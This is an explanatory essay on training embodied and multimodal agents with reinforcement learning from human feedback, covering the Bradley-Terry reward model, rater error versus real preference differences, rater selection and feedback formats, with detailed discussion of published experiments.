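# Training embodied and multimodal agents from human preferences, and whose preferences they learn

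## How human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. Most readers will know it from chatbots, but researchers developed its modern form on simulated robots and video games. They also use it to train embodied agents, which perceive and act in a physical or simulated space. Many of these agents are also multimodal, meaning they handle more than one kind of input or output, such as images, language and movement. Researchers use human judgements to train them because nobody knows how to write a program that scores how well an agent does most of the tasks one person might ask another to do around a house.

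If someone in a simulated house asks an agent to set a cup down near them, a programmer could award a point whenever the cup comes to rest within a metre of the speaker. That rule would accept a cup on the floor behind the speaker's chair, reject one on a table just out of range, and not apply if the speaker said "bring that mug over here". Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar request to explain why they sought an alternative to hand-written rewards. A reward for it would have to work for every way of phrasing or fulfilling the request, ignore the cup's colour, and define "near". The same DeepMind team had trouble even with much simpler words such as "lift". According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), a programmer scoring "lift" has to decide exactly how high an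 object must go and how much that height depends on the object.

Scripted scores do exist for a few such tasks. An agent trained on them for six tasks, including lifting, counting and naming colours, did well on those six but struggled when interacting with people. Scripted scores also tracked general quality only loosely. Across the team's agents, they had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the verdicts of people who interacted with the agents live, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the agents in the same order.

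### The training loop

At each step an agent receives an observation, say a camera image and the words just spoken, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it learns for picking actions. A recorded sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a segment. A reward is a number that measures how good a step was. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. The reward usually comes from a program, but here it comes from a reward model, a network that learns from raters' judgements to score behaviour no one has rated.

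*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that deep learning still uses. Its examples of tasks without a usable score were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple reward often produces behaviour that earns the reward but leaves the person dissatisfied. Earlier groups had already used human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler problems. Extending this to deep networks was difficult because they may need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can score. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used the reward model to score the rest.

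The agent acts, at first with an untrained policy that moves more or less at random, and the computer records what happens. Software then shows a rater pairs of segments from the recordings as clips of one or two seconds. The rater picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the pair drops out of the data. Any other judgement is stored as a preference label. Next, an optimiser fits the reward model to all the labels so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's scores. Raters then compare segments of the new policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same procedure as four repeated phases. In the 2017 version, the phases ran at the same time, with clips, labels and updated scores passing between them.

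Returning to the raters during training matters because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already rated, and the policy keeps producing behaviour that is different. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start and trained an agent on the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally over and over. Abramson and colleagues describe such models as local, meaning that their judgements are useful only for behaviour close to that of the current policy.

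Comparing behaviours is easy for raters because they only need to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. Demonstrating a task by steering a robot arm takes skill, and people may be unable to steer a robot whose body is very unlike their own. However, Bıyık points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that each comparison provides little information, so a robot may need many more comparisons than demonstrations.

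### From comparisons to scores

A rater says only "this one". The reward model has to produce numbers, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option. Write $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ for the model's reward at step $t$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of these rewards over the first and the second segment. Then

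$$\hat P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to both sums doesn't change the prediction. The data therefore can't determine a zero point for the rewards, so the researchers normalized them to an average of zero before training the policy.

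To fit the model, an optimiser searches for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\left[\mu_1\ln\hat P(\text{first preferred})+\mu_2\ln\hat P(\text{second preferred})\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the rater chose the first segment, the values are swapped if the rater chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same loss.

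Suppose the model's rewards sum to 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. The loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater picks the first segment, and $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, if the rater picks the second. Training on a label changes the difference between the sums in proportion to the prediction error. A label for the first segment widens the difference in proportion to 0.27, and a label for the second narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If many raters see this pair, these changes cancel out when 73 labels in 100 favour the first segment. With enough labels for a pair, and nothing else affecting the scores, the model therefore learns the share of labels that favour each segment.

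The formula has a weakness when the two sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, it puts the chance of the "wrong" answer at about 1 in 22,000, so one distracted click produces a loss of 10 and a large update to the model. People make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95% and cuts the loss from that click to about 3.

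### One scale for every rater

The formula has a single reward function and no term for which rater gave each label. All labels go into the same sum, as if every rater had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes in reporting them.

In the earlier pair, 73 of 100 labels favour the first segment. A hundred raters who all prefer the first, but each have a 27% chance of choosing the wrong label, would typically produce those labels. So would 73 raters who firmly prefer the first and 27 who firmly prefer the second. The fitted reward difference is 1 in both cases. A policy that maximises this reward will favour the first behaviour whenever it has the choice, rather than 73 times in 100, so the 27 raters who prefer the second never get it. If firm raters split evenly, the difference is zero, and the model scores the two behaviours as equally good although no rater thinks so.

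Replacing Bradley-Terry with the Thurstonian model, which Bıyık gives as an alternative, would still place all options on a single reward scale. The Thurstonian model adds normally distributed noise to each option's reward, which changes only the shape of the error around that scale.

For many tasks, pooling labels from different raters is the right thing to do. If the goal is a backflip and everyone knows it, raters who disagree about a clip are mostly disagreeing about what they saw. But researchers pool labels by default. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, observe that most methods treat labels from several people as though one person had given them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, similarly find that most studies assume a single distribution of labellers, and that even those with several users typically produce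 one policy. They add that a shared policy often neglects minority preferences, but they tested their own remedy in simulation, so it remains unclear how much real users lose.

In work on language models, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) breaks the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference, the rating task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers a true signal. The third part has drawn the most criticism. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on text annotation in which annotators disagreed because the material was ambiguous or their values differed, not only because they made mistakes.

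### Rater error and preference difference

A rater error is a label that differs from the one the rater would give with full attention and information. For example, a rater might compare two clips of a household robot putting a glass on a shelf and prefer the second because the robot was quicker. In that clip the glass ends up half over the edge, but the robot's arm blocks the view. The rater would choose the first clip after seeing the second from another camera angle.

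A preference difference is a disagreement between raters who have all judged correctly but want different things. For example, one person wants the robot to leave the medicines in plain sight on the kitchen counter, while another wants them in a cupboard, and a different camera angle would not resolve their disagreement.

Raters' mistakes and differences in what they want take very different mathematical forms. Chhan and colleagues simulate fallible raters by multiplying the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a rationality constant, $\beta$. For a difference of 1, a rater with $\beta=10$ picks the better segment almost every time, one with $\beta=0.1$ picks it 52% of the time, and one with $\beta=0$ chooses at random. Two further parameters make raters give more weight to the end of a clip and add accidental slips. The simulated raters' error rates fall mostly between 15% and 40%,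 a range the researchers chose to resemble the 12% to 37% that an earlier study observed in people. These parameters all model errors relative to a single reward function. A rater who wants something else needs a different reward function, and *Crowd-PrefRL* allows a minority of the crowd to have one.

The second kind of disagreement is common in household data. In *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark in which a simulated robot tidies a house, raters agreed little about where fruit, medicines and packaged food belong, because people keep these in different places. The benchmark treats placements that most raters agreed on as correct. Two other projects try to predict where a particular person would put an object. *My House, My Rules* (2021) collected arrangements from 75 people in a 3D simulator, and *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) collected 110,000 examples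 from 72 people.

The two kinds of disagreement look the same in the labels, however, and researchers often treat both as noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems, yet its entry for noise includes annotators who "make mistakes or disagree". A common way to measure noise, comparing labels with the reward that programmers wrote for the task, blurs the distinction further. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for two datasets from a simulated robot hand and finds that 60% of the human labels contradict the programmed reward in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper attributes this to the quality of the labels, but random choices would contradict the programmed reward only about half the time. Unless the samples are small, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 60%, and the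 raters were probably judging something the programmed reward leaves out. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues avoided one such mismatch by removing the penalties for large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, from their simulated tasks, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

DeepMind's reviewers came closer to separating rater errors from differences in preference when they examined 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them, the player was at fault. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* counts the other 41 as annotator errors, but in only 11 had a rater plainly mistaken a success for a failure. In 15, the rater was strict, for example about a row of potted plants that lay on their sides. The remaining 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about a shade of pink or about how many objects were in the room. A rater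 who wants the plants upright has a standard that others may not share, which is a preference difference or close to one. The ambiguous cases are mixed, since overlooking an object is an error but a borderline pink may have no right answer. The sample is small and contains only attempts marked as failures, so it yields no error rate, but it suggests that most of what is called "annotator error" can be something else.

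Asking the same person twice helps to separate inconsistency from preference. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 1,800 scenes, each with five reasonable things a robot might do, and asked which they preferred. Participants could choose several actions and chose 2.24 on average. Each participant saw 20 scenes a second time, without being told they were repeats. Someone whose answers change between showings is inconsistent, and the benchmark gives that person less weight in its overall scores. Disagreement between people who each stick to their answers is more likely to reflect preference, and the researchers found substantial variation between participants. However, they had chosen these ten from twenty volunteers for having the most divergent questionnaire answers, so ten randomly chosen people would probably disagree less. Repetition also misses some errors,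 because a rater who misreads the instruction the same way both times looks consistent.

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of rater error but doesn't resolve disagreement about goals. If raters share a goal and each errs independently 27% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 18% of the time and a majority vote of nine about 7%. If they want different things, extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the split. A pool of raters who split 27 to 73 instead of 73 to 27 would change the reward difference from 1 to −1, and the agent would learn the other behaviour.

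## Choosing the raters

Different raters can produce different agents, so a project has to decide whom to ask. Suppose a company is training a robot to help people out of a chair. Its developers know exactly what they meant by the task and need no training in the labelling software. But their time is expensive, and when they judge clips they are likely to miss whatever they forgot when they designed the task. Contractors cost less and can label for hours, but they judge by their instructions and tend to miss anything the instructions leave out. Crowdworkers, who sign up online for a few minutes' work, are cheaper still and far more numerous. They can tell whether the person ended up standing, but most have never seen such a robot, and some click at random to finish sooner.

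A physiotherapist would notice a grip that strains the shoulder. Domain experts like her charge much more than a crowdworker, and her training doesn't tell her how this man likes someone to handle him. He is the end user, the only one who can feel the grip and who knows whether he wanted help at all. Asking him costs little money but uses up his patience, and he may not recognise a risk that has never hurt him. His daughter, a bystander, might mind that the robot blocks the kitchen door. She sees only the behaviour that affects her, and the company has to go looking for her because she isn't a customer. (A community can also choose someone to judge on its behalf.)

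The last candidate is a scripted labeller, a program that simulates a rater by comparing known rewards, sometimes with added errors. It costs almost nothing and can run indefinitely, but it needs a score that someone has already programmed, so it can test a training method but can't teach the chair robot anything new. The experiments below compare developers, contractors, crowdworkers and scripted labellers. None of them used end users or bystanders, so what I have said about those two groups rests on reasoning alone.

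### The contractors of 2017

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, at three to five seconds a pair. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

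The contractors rated clips that the developers had no time to watch. Their instructions left little room for preferences of their own, so in effect they applied the developers' standard. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which a particular joint moved further to the right, and to use the joint's height to break ties. Contractors who rated clips of a video game first had to play it for five minutes, and then followed rules such as "pass as many cars as you can".

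To see how good the contractors' labels were, the researchers repeated the training with a scripted labeller that always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, people gave 700 labels per task and the scripted labeller gave 350, 700 or 1,400. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions had told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this taught the robot more than a similar bonus in the programmed reward did, so the improvement seems to be due to whoever wrote the instructions.

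On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on a scripted labeller's, or slightly worse. They often only matched the results from 40% fewer scripted labels. The researchers suggest that human labels may have been less effective because raters made mistakes, contractors on the same game judged differently, and an uneven pace of work bunched the labels around a few kinds of situation. With human labels the agent never cleared the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it can learn almost nothing from the score, whereas raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

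These comparisons are rough. Every result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average three runs for the games and five for the robots. An author labelled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. The authors also labelled all the behaviours that had no programmed score, including the backflip that Hopper learned from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The paper's best evidence that people can teach behaviours no program can score therefore comes from the people who chose those behaviours as goals.

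### A crowd against a scripted labeller

Seven years later, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues ran a larger comparison, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), in which a crowd taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. They recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform at Apple. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped a pair if most of its raters couldn't tell which clip was better. In each of ten rounds, the crowd judged 200 pairs per task, and 100 of those went into training. By my arithmetic, producing 1,000 training labels for each of the three tasks took about 280,000 judgements, which few projects could afford.

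The researchers measured each agent by the programmed reward it earned, as a fraction of what an agent trained directly on that reward earned. The first two columns of figures below cover agents trained on one round of labels, and the last two cover the period after the tenth round, when training continued without new labels.

| Task | People, first round | Scripted, first round | People, after last round | Scripted, after last round |
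|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave better results at first. The two kinds of label then gave nearly identical results, and later the scripted labeller's were better. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. At first the walker only flails about, and the crowd often called two clips equal. The scripted labeller never did, because one of the two sums is nearly always slightly higher, so it recorded a firm preference even when both clips showed only flailing.

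The late gap is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to tell clips apart once all of them look nearly right. But agreement among the participants rose during training from about 0.1 to 0.45, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers take this as a sign that the comparisons had become easier. I think it is at least as likely that the participants had come to share a standard that differed from the programmed reward. That reward was used both to generate the scripted labels and to measure success, so any such difference would make the human labels look worse.

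The walking agent's behavior supports this reading. People tried to teach it to walk, but it learned to run, with both feet off the ground at once. The researchers had taken their walking instructions from the 2017 experiments, which ranked moving to the right first and staying high second. Running satisfies both criteria, so even fifty careful people per clip would not have corrected it if they were following the instructions.

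High agreement does not reliably indicate useful labels either. Agents trained only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement did worse than agents trained on 100 random pairs at standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and about the same at running.

An earlier experiment spent less on its crowd workers and got noisier labels. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk two recordings of a trained agent and asked which performed better. They collected six labels for each of the 132 ordered pairs of 12 recordings and took the majority label. They expected poor accuracy, since some workers might choose at random, but their method still learned good policies for many of the games. It failed on Enduro because the labels were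 too noisy.

Chhan and colleagues' figure of 12% to 37% for human error comes from this work. Brown and colleagues measured the accuracy of the majority label, after discarding pairs without a clear majority, so a single worker probably errs more often than that.

Enduro is also the game on which the 2017 contractors did so well. They had played it, they saw clips of under two seconds, and they had a written rule about overtaking. The Mechanical Turk workers had to decide for themselves what good performance meant. The training methods differed too, so we can't tell from these two results which difference mattered. But the results suggest that "human error rate" describes the whole labelling set-up, not just the people in it.

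### When raters only steer the search

In all these experiments, a wrong label changes what the agent is trying to achieve. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), that makes wrong labels less harmful. Raters influence only where the robot explores, and the robot learns its policy separately.

A rater sees two situations that the robot has already reached, along with the goal, and clicks on the one that is closer to the goal. In the main experiment the goal was a simulated kitchen with a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet all open. A network called the goal selector learns from these clicks, through the Bradley-Terry model, to estimate a distance $d(s,g)$ between any situation $s$ and the goal $g$. The software then picks a situation for the robot to return to, with probability

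$$P(s)=\frac{e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{-\alpha d(s',g)}}$$

where the sum covers every situation reached so far. The robot goes back there, moves at random for a while, and adds whatever it reaches to the list. The number $\alpha$ sets how far the software trusts the raters. At zero it ignores them and picks every situation equally often.

Suppose the robot has reached only two situations, and mistaken clicks have put a dead end at distance 1 and a promising situation at distance 3. With $\alpha=1$, the software still picks the promising one $1/(1+e^2)$, or 12%, of the time, so the mistake slows the robot down but doesn't stop it from taking the promising route.

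The policy learns from the recordings by hindsight relabelling. If the robot set out to open the microwave but opened the cabinet instead, the recording becomes an example of how to open the cabinet. That example is correct regardless of what any rater thought, so a bad label can waste the robot's time but can't teach it a wrong way to reach the goal. A policy that maximises a learned reward lacks this protection, because errors can create a false peak in the reward and the policy may settle there.

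The drawback is that HuGE fixes the goal in advance, so raters judge how near the robot is to the goal but have no say in what it should be. Two people who disagree about where the medicines belong would have to give the robot two different goals. The method therefore handles rater error well but does not address differences in preference.

Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with a scripted labeller. HuGE ended up as successful as a version that always explored from the best situation, and it beat a method that learned a reward from comparisons. It still succeeded when the labels were very noisy, but took longer.

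The researchers then tried the kitchen task with 109 non-experts living in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels in all. They suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes. The robot did better with these labels than with scripted ones or with 1,670 labels from four people. But the larger group gave 60% more labels, so the improvement over the four-person group can't be attributed to variety among the raters. The researchers claim only that variety did no harm. They also tested a physical robot, which started from five demonstrations of each task. A single annotator then gave 130 labels for picking up and placing objects and 150 for drawing the letter U.

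The 109 non-experts in 13 countries were unpaid acquaintances of the project's collaborators, so they were not a representative sample of the world's public. Of these, 78 lived in the United States or Spain, 53 were aged 18 to 24, and 43 had a graduate or professional degree. People doing a favour for a friend probably pay more attention than strangers paid by the click. The experiment is good evidence that judging progress towards a visible goal takes no special training, but weaker evidence about how well anonymous crowds would judge it.

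### Training and filtering a paid crowd

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, used a crowd closer to a commercial one. They paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, from many professions, none of whom had worked in robotics or reinforcement learning. Each worker received a task description, judging standards, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. They mixed in clips that experts had already labelled and threw out crowd labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked labels as they came in and revised the task descriptions where workers kept making mistakes.

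To test this pipeline, experts labelled 300 segments from a simulated driving task, a left turn at a junction. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 segments each under three conditions: with only the task description, with the examples added, and with the filter added as well. Their agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%.

That figure comes from one task, and the filter partly guarantees it by removing labels from workers who disagree with the experts. This is useful when the disagreement is rater error, but the filter would also remove the real preferences of a worker who consistently favors more cautious driving than the experts do, so the remaining labels reflect the experts' preferences.

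Yuan and colleagues then compared policies trained on crowd labels, scripted labels and hand-written rewards. All the training was offline, meaning that the policies learned only from existing recordings. The table gives their results for one learning algorithm. In the first three rows, 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. The driving rows give the share of successful trips.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
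|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running and hopping (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Finding a way through mazes (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Driving among cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |

Crowd labels come close to scripted ones on almost every task, and both tend to fall short of a hand-written reward. Across the three driving tasks, crowd labels averaged 71% and the hand-written reward, which had eight terms and took many rounds of tuning, averaged 70%. The researchers report this as a match, but crowd labels did better only on the left turn, and the hand-written reward did better on the other two tasks.

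The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of rater. With a second algorithm, agents on the running and hopping tasks scored about 50 when trained on crowd labels and 51 on scripted labels, compared with 78 on the hand-written reward. With a third, they scored 52 on crowd labels and 75 on scripted labels, but with a different reward model design they scored 72 on crowd labels and 63 on scripted labels. I wouldn't draw a general ranking of crowd and scripted labels from these numbers.

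In each of five Atari games, with 2,000 labelled pairs per game, agents trained on the crowd's labels outscored those trained on the scripted labeller's, though only narrowly in three. Q*bert, where the contractors of 2017 had failed, was one of the clear wins, at about 11,300 points to 8,200. The Q*bert recordings came from agents that had already played for a long time, which may have made the raters' job easier.

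A project can also get more from a crowd by choosing which pairs to show it. Yuan and colleagues collected 100 crowd labels on random pairs and 100 on pairs where several reward models disagreed. The second set raised the score from 47 to 64 on a maze task and from 43 to 63 on a hopping task. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two tasks with three training runs each.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, which is used to select the pairs that raters compare. With scripted labels that imitate one slightly erratic person, choosing pairs by their expected information did at least as well as choosing at random for all five methods. With labels from a human crowd, none of the five predicted the raters' choices well, so success with scripted labels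 doesn't establish that a selection method will work with a crowd. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor predictions to the raters' differing preferences and say that their method suits a single annotator. Careless labels would also make choices hard to predict, so the poor predictions alone don't prove their explanation.

### Do experts rate better?

There is little evidence that experts are better raters. The 2017 experiments don't allow a comparison, because authors and contractors never labelled the same task. In *Uni-RLHF*, the crowd came to agree with the experts almost perfectly after five examples and a filter, but the task was judging left turns in a car, which most adults understand. The result might be very different for a surgical robot.

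Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators judging text from language models agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. So ordinary annotators can be a poor substitute for experts. It is unclear how far this applies to robots, since checking whether a cup reached the table doesn't take the specialized knowledge needed to check an answer about tax law.

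Both comparisons also treat the expert's answer as correct, which makes sense when raters make mistakes but not when they have different preferences. In the chair example, the physiotherapist's judgment should count for more on whether a grip is safe, and the man's should count for more on whether the robot is moving too fast for comfort. Yuan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which even experts' labels often differed from labels scripted from a programmed reward.

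Experts may be more useful for giving demonstrations than for comparing clips. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined expert demonstrations with comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Without access to the games' own scores, their agents beat a pure imitation method in seven of nine games and played better than humans in two. A few expert demonstrations can give the agent a start, and people with less training can then judge what it does.

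I think a project should pay for experts when a clip contains something that non-experts can't see, and otherwise spend the money on better instructions and examples. In the experiments above, those seem to have made at least as much difference as the raters' background.

### What to record about raters

Most of the doubts in this section arise because facts about who labelled what are missing. Those facts are easy to record during labelling and often impossible to record afterwards.

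Every label should carry an identifier for the person who gave it, which can be a random code. Without one, researchers can't tell whether 27 dissenting labels came from 27 people or one careless person, and can't weight raters by reliability. Identifiers also show how unequal the contributions are. Metcalf and colleagues' participants gave 138 judgements each on average, but the most active gave 1,897 and some gave only one. Because the platform kept participants anonymous, the researchers have no ages, occupations or other personal details, and can't say whether any group judged differently.

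A project should state plainly where it found its raters, who could have taken part, and whom it removed and why. Torne and colleagues do this well, so readers can learn that their crowd consisted of acquaintances. If a filter rejected some raters, I would keep their labels in a separate file, because those labels may be the only record of people who wanted something else.

Pay changes how people work. Metcalf and colleagues paid a fixed amount per pair, based on the expected time. This rewards anyone who clicks faster than expected. The record should give the rate, what raters earned per hour, and whether they could lose money for a wrong answer or for answering "can't tell".

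Teams should save the exact instructions they give raters, including examples, and record the date of every change. Christiano and colleagues published theirs, and seven years later those instructions help explain why a robot that was supposed to walk learned to run. When a team revises the instructions partway through, as Yuan and colleagues did, the labels from before and after the change are answers to slightly different questions.

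The record should also include the language of the instructions and how well each rater reads it. Metcalf and colleagues required their participants to read English, which would have excluded a large part of the population in many of the 46 countries. A project that translates its instructions should keep every version, since the words for "near" or "tidy" in different languages may not cover the same cases.

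Finally, the rater's relation to the task should be recorded for each task: developer, contractor, expert, user, bystander or stranger. Christiano and colleagues note under their results that an author labelled Reacher and Cheetah. Without that note, readers would have credited the contractors with two successes that came from an author's labels.

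## Choosing what raters see and what they are asked

After choosing raters, researchers have to decide what the raters will watch and what question they will answer. Suppose a robot carries a cup of tea to a woman. She could compare two recordings of the robot, score one recording, press a button while the robot moves, or take hold of its arm. These kinds of feedback mean different things and require different amounts of effort from her.

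### Six ways to ask

When a rater compares two short clips, the label records only which was better. The comparison takes her a few seconds and requires no rating scale, and the label can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. But a short clip leaves out what happened before and after it. The label also doesn't record when both clips were bad, such as when a robot that spills half the tea is preferred to one that spills all of it.

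She could instead watch a whole recording and mark the moments when the robot got closer to its goal or further away, as DeepMind's raters did for agents in its simulated Playhouse. One viewing can yield several labels, and she sees each moment in context. But she has to stay alert throughout, and she can easily miss gradual changes, such as a cup tilting slowly over ten seconds, because no single moment stands out.

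When raters give a single rating, such as four out of five, they judge a recording against their own standard. This takes only one viewing, and low ratings can show that every recording so far has been poor. The method fails when raters' standards differ, because one person may give a three where another gives a four, even if they would rank the recordings identically.

With live scalar feedback, a person scores an agent from moment to moment as it acts. Researchers disagree about what the score means, and *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes three interpretations. TAMER treats it as a reward for the step just taken, while COACH treats it as an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. GUIDE accepts any value from −1 to 1 and uses it directly as a reward. The person has to watch continuously, and if they react a second late, they score the wrong moment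 unless the software shifts the scores back in time.

The woman could also correct the robot by moving its arm. Software can treat this as a comparison in which she prefers the new movement to the old one, with the added information of which direction is better. But she must be able to reach the arm and move it safely. Corrections also mix intended changes with accidental ones. If she pushes the arm closer to her face while leveling the cup, the software can't determine which change she wanted.

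Free text lets a rater give reasons and raise issues nobody thought to ask about. But someone has to interpret it, since "too fast" could refer to the whole journey or only to the last half metre. It also omits any problems the rater didn't think to mention.

### Effort for people with paralysis

How tiring a format is depends on who uses it. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with raters from the group the robot is meant to serve, ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. They watched recordings of a robot fetching things for a meal, filmed from a seated user's viewpoint and from overhead, then said how fast it should move, how often it should announce its actions and how far away it should stay. Everyone tried a questionnaire, paired comparisons and free text, in varying order.

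The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and free text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped that task after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41, or one every 44 seconds. The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison. Participants rated free text as less demanding than comparisons on every measure of workload. They also found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, though it scored slightly worse on effort and frustration, mostly because of one participant who had just finished the comparisons.

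Showing raters every pair is an extreme way to run comparisons, and they would have fewer to judge if software picked only the informative pairs. The questionnaire was also the fastest option, so a short questionnaire may be enough when developers already know which settings matter.

The comments ran from 4 to 226 words, and a language model turned them into rules. It first sorted each comment by the need behind it, using a framework from occupational therapy, and then wrote rules such as keeping a medium distance but a larger one when approaching from the side. In early trials without the sorting step, the model made severe logical errors. Participants mostly approved of the final rules, and three occupational therapists judged them safe. The therapists also noticed that the system didn't adjust for a person's diagnosis unless that person mentioned it. The study is good evidence that free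 text is less tiring than exhaustive comparison, but it doesn't establish that free text leads to better behaviour, because no robot carried out the rules.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

Live scoring produces plenty of data, but a rater's standard can drift. Ji and Chen argue that people first reward an agent for exploring at all and later expect it to reach the goal. The same move might then score high in the second minute and low in the ninth, which would give contradictory examples to a network trained to predict the scores. Pref-GUIDE therefore uses only the order of scores that a person gave within a few seconds of each other.

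Ji and Chen used only existing recordings from GUIDE, in which 50 people had each guided agents for 5 minutes in a bowling game and for 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Each sample pairs a score with three consecutive images and the agent's actions. The software takes ten consecutive samples, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, giving 45 preference labels. The sample with the higher score is preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on the full scale), in which case the label is a tie. The window then moves forward by one sample.

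Suppose a person gives three neighbouring samples scores of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.20. The top two are close enough to count as a tie, and both beat the last. Seven minutes later the person has become stricter and gives similar behaviour 0.10, 0.14 and −0.30. The new scores contradict the earlier ones, but the comparisons are the same.

At two samples a second, ten minutes of feedback produces about 1,200 scores and nearly 11,000 distinct pairs. Pairing the scores creates more training data without adding any human judgement. The pairs also come from a single stretch of play, so they compare one moment with the next, whereas ordinary paired segments can compare two ways of handling the same situation.

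The evidence for drift itself is mixed. Ji and Chen plotted each person's samples and found that similar behaviour often received very different scores. But the plots don't show when people gave each score, so carelessness could produce the same pattern. A better argument is that agents did worse when the researchers removed either the five-second windows or the band for ties.

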